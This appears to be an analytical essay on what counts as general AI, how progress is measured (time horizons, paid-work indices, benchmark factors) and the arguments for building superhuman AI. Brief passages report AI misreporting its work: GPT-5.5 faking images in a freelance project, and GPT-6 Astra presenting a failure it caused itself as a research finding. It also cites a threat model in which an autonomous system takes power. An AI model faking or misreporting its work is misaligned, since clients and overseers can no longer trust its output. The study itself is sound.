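Both sides define "general" in a way that is little help in judging current AI. Allowing unlimited time and memory makes it too easy to qualify, since a laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, including one that learns, and nobody calls a laptop generally intelligent. Requiring competence at all possible problems makes it too hard, and the "no free lunch" argument has the same flaw.

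SAI also reintroduces much of the generality it was supposed to replace. Goldfeder and colleagues define it as intelligence that can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do, and can also handle tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. But a system that could learn to beat people at everything important would be very general in the ordinary sense, and would probably reach Aguirre's superhuman level too, so the question of whether to build it would be just as pressing under the new name.

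### Time horizons

The best known evidence on long tasks comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than the expert.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

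chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* were 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 80-hour tasks.

The horizon was about an hour for the best models of March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable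 answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The individual figures are rough. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

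A long time horizon is also weak evidence of generality. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its November report included some tasks that require judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

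### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index covers far more kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects done through the website Upwork, in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they judge the AI's work acceptable.

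The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), reported that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the gain came from software that had a second agent inspect the work as a demanding client would and send it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others. A US export-control order interrupted the test after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

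With a score of 16%, the best system failed at more than four-fifths of the work. Any one freelancer would also fail most of the 240 projects, since few architects can animate a video and produce an audio track as well. The score therefore does not show that the system is less general than a person. The index compares AI with a whole market of specialists, which makes it closer to a test for superhuman general-purpose AI than for human-level AI.

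The research group Epoch AI used a lower bar, the work of its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks like those its employees do (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

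A careful junior researcher would probably have caught some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. But it was good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Epoch later tried the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither met the employee standard.

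OpenAI's agents perform unevenly on the company's own research tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such internal figures with estimates that extend METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

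That comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as forecasts of what AI can do in an office. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI is improving, because real work also depends on context that outsiders lack. METR compares its human testers to new hires, who also take longer than experienced employees.

### Aguirre's list of gaps, 21 months later

Aguirre based his list of abilities in which AI still fell short of human experts mainly on mid-2024 systems. By March 2025 he considered one of these abilities, reasoning, essentially solved. He expected known techniques to close the gap for most of the others. The table shows how AI performed on the main abilities in late 2026.

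| Ability | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Planning | Large gains. Within six months, the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty, as Mantell and Stewart report. Projects of several weeks were still unreliable in METR's June assessment. |
| Flexible problem-solving | Large gains. The best models match or beat ordinary people at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. |
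| Agency | Large gains. Agents carry out research tasks of a few days, under human direction. |
| Truth-grounding (not making things up) | Still a problem. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model. |
| Learning and memory | Partial gains, mostly within a single task. |
| Originality | Strong in mathematics, weak in research design. |
| Self-direction | Little evidence. People still choose the goals in the work described above. |
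| Seeing and hearing | Better, judging by GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. |
| Embodiment | Unknown from these tests, none of which uses a robot. |

The memory row is the hardest to judge. The best models can learn a new ARC-AGI-3 game, provided that they or their software keep a good record of their reasoning. But playing does not change a model's weights, so without that record it would have to learn the game again. The gap has mostly closed if such a record counts as memory, but it remains large if memory means getting better at a job over the years, as people do.

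The evidence on AI's originality is mixed. AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. But Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. METR did rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

How easily a computer can check the answer explains this split better than Aguirre's categories do, since proving a theorem and designing a test both take originality. Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward a correct proof or a working program millions of times, but they can't easily do so for a good choice of research topic, whose value may not be clear for years. The same difference would explain why models do better at Epoch's coding and data analysis tasks than at its graphic design tasks.

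### How much of this is about words?

Most people in this debate could agree on everything in the last three sections and still give different answers, because they are asking about different things.

| Label | What it requires | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's general-purpose AI | Breadth, at any level of skill | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues' general intelligence | Breadth, with the depth of an individual person | Yes, in their view |
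| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Breadth without serious gaps, at the level of a well-educated adult | Not as of GPT-5 |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Breadth, adaptability and autonomy, at the level of top experts | No |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' SAI | Adaptability, at a level beyond humans | No; they propose it as a goal |

Hendrycks and colleagues do not dispute that AI can pass a PhD-level exam, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it can run a research project for a month unaided. LeCun's group objects to the word "general" but accepts that people can learn a very wide range of things.

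Even with a shared vocabulary, people would still disagree about how far existing methods can go. Aguirre thinks they will probably close most of the gaps, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think an important component may be missing. Fast progress on checkable tasks fits both views, because today's training methods work best on those tasks. Progress on judgment would be more informative, but it is harder to measure. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November report, expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

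## Do generality and capability rise together?

Developers can raise capability without raising generality, as they did with chess and Go programs. In language models, however, the two have mostly risen together. People who want to allow powerful narrow AI but ban superhuman general-purpose AI are assuming that developers can build the first without the second.

### Superhuman at one game

Generality and capability don't have to rise together in intelligent systems. Game-playing programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo are superhuman but narrow, while small language models are general but weak.

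Narrow skill can be fragile, though. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They found that after getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, an attacker could gradually surround the ring and capture it. KataGo tended not to react until it was too late to save the ring.

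One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at settings where even top professionals normally lose. The researcher also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it once after giving it a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developer responded by training the program on positions from attacks like these. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack still won 56% of games, even when KataGo searched heavily before each move. The original attack had won more often, so the extra training probably helped, but it did not fix the problem.

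A program's ability can therefore be uneven even within one game. The expert learned a new strategy by watching a machine use it, while KataGo had to be retrained and still lost. These experiments didn't test whether a more general system would have noticed the danger, and people regularly find ways to trick general-purpose models too.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

Language models tend to gain skills together, so a model's score in arithmetic reveals a lot about its score in common-sense reasoning. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores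 that accounts for the most variation among models. This average, called the first component, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three components together accounted for about 97%.

A simplified case helps to show how strong a pattern that is. Suppose that there are *K* tests, that all of them vary by the same amount, and that every pair has the same correlation, *r*. The first component then accounts for this share of the variation:

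share = (1 + (*K* − 1) · *r*) ÷ *K*

If the eight tests were unrelated, the share would be 12.5%. For it to reach 80%, each pair of tests would need a correlation of about 0.77.

Ruan and colleagues also compared the first component with training compute. The 77 models came from 21 families, each a set of similar models of different sizes. Within each family, the relationship was close to a straight line:

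*S* = *θ* · log *C* + *ν*

Here *S* is a model's score on the first component and *C* is its training compute. The constants *θ* and *ν* differ between families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Within a family, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to *S*. This held even for StarCoder, a family trained specifically on computer code.

Later studies, some with much newer models, found a strong common factor too. They include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

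| Study | Data | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |

For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual figure for tests of human intelligence at 40–60%.

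Part of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. If a psychologist tested toddlers alongside adults, the adults would score higher on nearly every test, so scores on different tests would look closely related. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns of the same effect in datasets that run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found a similar drop on a slightly different measure, from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the size of that drop is very uncertain. The common factor is still large after these corrections.

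Models may also be starting to specialize. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share peaked at 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, then fell to 64% after the first reasoning models arrived. But the last group contained only four models, so this is very weak evidence.

Krakauer also subtracted the common factor from the scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. I don't think this means that models trade some skills for others.

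The common factor weighted the five tests almost equally, so once it was removed, the remainders of each model's scores had to add up to roughly zero. That alone would make the average correlation between tests about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

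Zhu tested whether a single score leaves out useful information by predicting each of twelve benchmarks from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid or agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. So there is more than one dimension, but those beyond the first add little to the predictions.

All these studies include only language models. A Go program would score zero on every benchmark. The common factor therefore shows that capabilities rise together in systems that developers have trained to be general, but it can't show that an attempt to build a narrow system would fail.

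### General models against specialists

OpenAI compared general and specialized systems more directly in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It started with o1, a general model that had learned to reason at length before answering. It then trained o1 further on programming problems and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing among its answers. OpenAI named the result o1-ioi, after the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It also tested an early version of o3, a newer general model, without the hand-designed procedure.

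| System | CodeForces rating | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an older general model | 808 | 11% of competitors |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2,214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8% |

Specialization raised o1's rating on CodeForces, a website that runs programming contests, by 541 points, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the selection procedure. The next general model scored 510 points higher than the specialized o1.

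The procedure took a lot of work to design. At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs it had also generated, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. A scoring system then chose which programs to submit, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem. o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored about 156.

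On the same problems and with the same limit, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI used a much simpler rule to select its answers, submitting the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had also learned its own method of checking its work, which was to write a slow but simple program and compare that program's answers with those of its faster one.

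This was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more compute than o1, and the version tested on the IOI problems was trained on newer data. A fair test would give two teams the same budget and let one of them spend it all on programming. Still, the comparison shows that a specialist's lead may not last long if general models are improving quickly.

Specialized methods can still add a lot to a general model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar process of generating, grouping and ranking programs. This brought gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI.

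A similar shift happened in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, systems built for mathematics. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold level with general-purpose reasoning models that worked in ordinary language, the South China Morning Post reported. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access, and the company said it had not built the model specifically for the Olympiad, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

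Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems. The Independent reported that the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score of 35 out of 42, while OpenAI tested its model outside the competition. Both models failed the sixth problem, as did 569 of the 630 students, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

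As with o3, the general models were newer than the specialists they outperformed. "General-purpose" also describes what a model can do, and doesn't mean its developers neglected mathematics in training.

### Why would the two rise together?

One explanation is that different tasks require some of the same skills. An accountant and a physicist both need arithmetic, and almost every office task involves understanding instructions. A model that improves at any of these skills will do better at many tasks.

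Learning one task can also make another easier to learn. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with small neural networks and an artificial puzzle. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Each of four simple tasks uses a different set of four positions, and a harder task uses all 16.

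Of 40 networks trained on the four simple tasks and the hard task together, 27 learned the hard task. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it, even after two billion examples. The successful networks probably solved the simple tasks first, then combined the answers. Training on a wider range of tasks was the only approach that worked, even for someone who cared only about the hard one.

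Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know how often real tasks behave this way. They point out that a self-driving car can learn to drive without training on the huge collections of text used for language models.

Tasks can also interfere with each other through what Goldfeder and colleagues describe as "negative transfer", in which they compete for space in a network or pull its weights in different directions. Some large models reduce the problem by sending each query through only part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as evidence that even general systems work best by specializing internally. That may be right, but the company that builds such a model still has a single product that handles all of the tasks.

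The third explanation is commercial. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion. A company that sells the model to 100 industries has to recover an average of only $10 million from each, whereas a company that sells to one industry has to recover all of it there. Companies therefore have a reason to work on many skills at once, even if progress in one doesn't improve the others.

Epoch AI imagines two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so developers can only make a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Narrow AI has much better prospects in the contingent world, because a developer could stop paying for the abilities it didn't want.

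Epoch found some weak evidence for the contingent world. After the common factor, the next largest pattern in its data distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that progress on them did not automatically carry over to mathematics. Epoch sees stronger evidence in the money developers spend on training data for particular industries, although training on one industry's tasks might still help with others.

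### Making small or narrow models from general ones

Developers can also start with a large general model and shrink it. In distillation, they train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small models made by combining distillation with pruning, which removes parts of a network. The developers repeatedly pruned a larger model and trained what was left to imitate a teacher, which took far less computation than training each small model from scratch.

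The Ministral models are still general. To make a narrow model, Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model with about a billion weights, then trained it further on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python code better than models they trained from scratch or by distillation.

But they could not find a separate part of the network that handled Python. Removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model's skills are spread throughout the network and tangled together. They did not test whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities. In their small puzzle-solving networks, pruning often left enough of an unwanted skill that a little retraining could bring it back. Training that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero removed such a skill more thoroughly.

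If the best way to build a strong narrow model is to start with a general one, someone would still have to build general models in a world of narrow AI, though those models might not have to be superhuman. Aguirre suggests spending perhaps half of a computing budget on general training and the rest on a small range of tasks. In theory, the resulting model would be superhuman at those tasks and roughly human-level at everything else. The o1-ioi system was a modest step in this direction, since OpenAI started with a general model and made it much better at one thing.

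### Does scaling make generality inevitable?

Some people argue that generality will emerge from larger training runs whether or not anyone wants it. Because predicting text well takes so many different skills, models that improve at it with more compute should keep acquiring new ones, including some that nobody asked for. If that is right, a company that only wanted a better text predictor would end up with a more general system anyway. (The claim that competition makes development inevitable is separate, because it concerns companies and governments.)

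Go programs are a clear counterexample to the simplest version of this argument. Scaling up a Go program doesn't make it general, because it trains only on Go. Scale seems to produce generality only when the training data is broad, and developers choose the data.

The argument is much stronger for models trained on broad data. It fits the results from Ruan and colleagues, who found that more compute raised the common factor in family after family of models. StarCoder's general score also rose with compute, even though its developers were aiming for a coding model. But even its training data was broader than it sounds, because code comes with comments and documentation in ordinary language.

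The answer also depends on which kind of generality we mean. If a model's scores rise on every task, it will pass more of them at any fixed pass mark, so its breadth increases, but its ability to learn from experience may not. Epoch AI tests this ability by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported little evidence that the models learned from one game to the next. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 two months later were far more impressive, but that test measured learning within a game.

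Even breadth may become more expensive. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks that developers selected. If we live in Epoch's contingent world, each new ability needs its own data and computation, and models will keep getting broader only while companies keep paying for both.

It is therefore too strong to call generality "inevitable". It is a predictable result of training large models on broad data, which companies choose to do. Even if that training were certain to produce generality, it wouldn't follow that anyone should do it.

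### Can developers hold one property back?

Aguirre's proposal depends on preventing any one system from becoming highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that this is "not as easy as one might like", because pushing very hard on any one of these properties tends to raise the others.

Aguirre worries most about autonomy, since it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. One suggestion is to train "myopic" models that are bad at planning. Another is to build "oracles" that answer questions, except those about what actions to take.

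The concession goes too far as a general rule. Decades of work on chess programs made them vastly better at chess without making them more general. But chess has fixed rules, and everything that matters is on the board. Driving also seems narrow, and Aguirre notes that fairly small AI systems can do it reasonably well, but making them reliable enough to trust with people's lives takes extensive knowledge of the real world. A good driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to run after it, which takes more than knowing how to steer. Developers can probably keep a system narrow when its task is as self-contained as chess, but this will be harder when the task can involve almost anything that happens on a street.

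## What is the case for building superhuman general-purpose AI?

Most supporters of superhuman general-purpose AI argue first that it could improve human health and prosperity. They also argue that delay will lead to preventable deaths, that a hostile rival might build it first, that defenders and safety researchers will need it, and that competition makes it inevitable. Only some of these arguments require a system that is both superhuman and general.

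### A century of medicine in ten years

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a detailed account of the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would use a computer as a remote employee does, and work unsupervised on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Such a system would be superhuman, general and autonomous, and at the top of the speed range it would come close to Aguirre's minimum for superintelligence.

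Amodei predicts that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, powerful AI would produce the progress in biology and medicine that human researchers would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A few people make most of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and many discoveries come years later than they could have. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool.

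Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He lists other limits on what intelligence can do, including missing data, chaotic systems, the laws of physics, and people's laws and habits. A superintelligent particle physicist, for example, might still have to wait for data from a bigger accelerator. AI's recent mathematical proofs fit this account, since proofs don't require laboratory work.

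| Area | What Amodei thinks possible 5–10 years after powerful AI | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Drug-resistant strains may persist |
| Cancer | 95% fewer deaths and new cases, or better | Some rare cancers may remain |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions tied to brain structure may be harder |
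| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years | Nobody could confirm it so soon |
| Developing countries | Half of the health benefits reach even the poorest, and economies grow by 20% a year | The growth rate is a "dream scenario" |
| Peace and democracy | Gains only if people fight for them | AI also helps propaganda and surveillance |

Amodei says all of these are guesses, and at least one goes beyond the trend he cites for it. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a hundred years, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years.

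He is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because corruption and weak institutions can make a good plan fail. If an economy grew 20% a year and its population stayed the same size, an average income of $2,000, roughly that of sub-Saharan Africa, would pass $12,000 in ten years. He also expects that AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense, and admits that no one has worked out what should replace it.

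Amodei's essay describes a world in which everything goes right, so it can't show whether the benefits are worth the risk, but it does make a serious argument for generality. Amodei calls AlphaFold a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He wants AI to be a "virtual biologist" that chooses and directs experiments and invents new methods, because a tool that only analyzes data doesn't speed up most of the work. Google DeepMind's mission statement, which Aguirre quotes, expressed a broader version of the same idea: "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else".

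Aguirre replies that AI tools could deliver the beneficial technologies without superhuman general-purpose AI. Even if they couldn't, a cure for cancer would still be worth having 20 years later. The benefits are therefore a reason to build such AI at some point, but supporters need a further argument for building it soon.

### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and those who die before a cure for aging arrives will not benefit from it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient remains in danger without the operation, unlike someone who declines to play Russian roulette, the game to which critics of AI often compare building superintelligence.

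Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

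(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

1 − *x* > 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.029

*x* < 0.971

On these assumptions, a launch raises the average person's expected lifespan unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 97%.

Most of that figure comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. With Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan, a 33-year-old would have 117 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be about 66%. Bostrom also allows for changes in the quality of life. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, each year would count double, and even the 20-year gain would justify a risk of up to 67%.

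Average lifespan can rise even when most people die. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The same calculation would then favor a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people if the other three lived for another 1,400 years, because the average remaining lifespan would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost no one would accept such a launch. Bostrom does not present 97% as an acceptable risk, and the rest of the paper adds some of what the simple calculation leaves out.

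The most important addition is the option to wait. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Launching immediately would give people 700 expected years (0.5 × 1,400). Waiting a little over nine years would reduce the risk to 19% and raise the expected figure to about 910 years, even though in this model a fifth of the people alive at the start would die during the wait. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is:

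*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) · ln[ *p* · (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk today, *m*₀ is the death rate before launch and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year). Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 a year to match the 40 years that people have left on average. The actual worldwide death rate is under 1% a year, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. The speed of safety progress is *r*, which equals −ln(1 − *g*) if the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year. If *t* comes out at zero or below, the model recommends launching immediately. The formula gives these waiting times:

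| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If safety research is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. A long wait is also unnecessary if the research is very fast, because the work is soon done.

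Bostrom's other refinements mostly lengthen the wait a little. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so he counts each extra year of life as worth slightly less than the one before. He advises developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

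The answer changes much more if future generations count. Waiting is harmful in Bostrom's model because each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. Humanity's yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI is presumably far lower. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and that only humanity's survival matters. If the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk is just under 1%.

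Launching can still make sense before safety is perfect. Binder (2021) used a similar model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so the people who decide when to launch might take more risk than humanity as a whole should.

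In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside the analysis for future generations to keep the paper from growing even longer. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A LessWrong commenter on the paper called the calculation technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy, and predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

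Bostrom's argument also depends on superintelligence being the only quick route to a cure for aging. He acknowledges that specialized AI or ordinary medicine might provide one first. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because no more people would die during that wait than now die in ten years. Since his case for hurrying rests on medical benefits, it supports building a superhuman general-purpose system only if nothing narrower can provide them in time.

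### If a rival would build it anyway

President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Trump was using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. He did not say how capable or general the winning systems had to be.

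Trump had told reporters nine days earlier that winning would itself help with AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures, but said losing the country's edge over China would be a national security threat.

Amodei made a more careful version of the argument in 2024. He thinks AI-powered authoritarianism would be "too terrible to contemplate", so democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Even a temporary lead might be enough if the coalition could use it to gain a lasting advantage.

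The first reply is that the winner might not keep the power. Aguirre argues that a superhuman, autonomous system would absorb power instead of granting it to its builders, so the winner of an unchecked race would be "AI itself". If he is right, an American superintelligence and a Chinese one would be equally bad for both countries. But if a government could reliably control such a system, it would matter a great deal which government built it first. The rivalry argument therefore assumes that builders can solve the control problem while racing.

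The conclusion also depends on the alternative to racing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we value a world in which our side wins at 1, a rival's victory at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0, and that a rival building alone would run a 10% risk of catastrophe. Letting the rival build alone is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so racing is better as long as its risk of catastrophe is below 55%. But if both sides could reach an enforceable agreement not to build, and the resulting world is worth 0.8, racing is worse whenever that risk is above 20%. People who favor racing usually have the first comparison in mind and people who favor a treaty have the second, so their underlying disagreement is about whether an agreement could hold.

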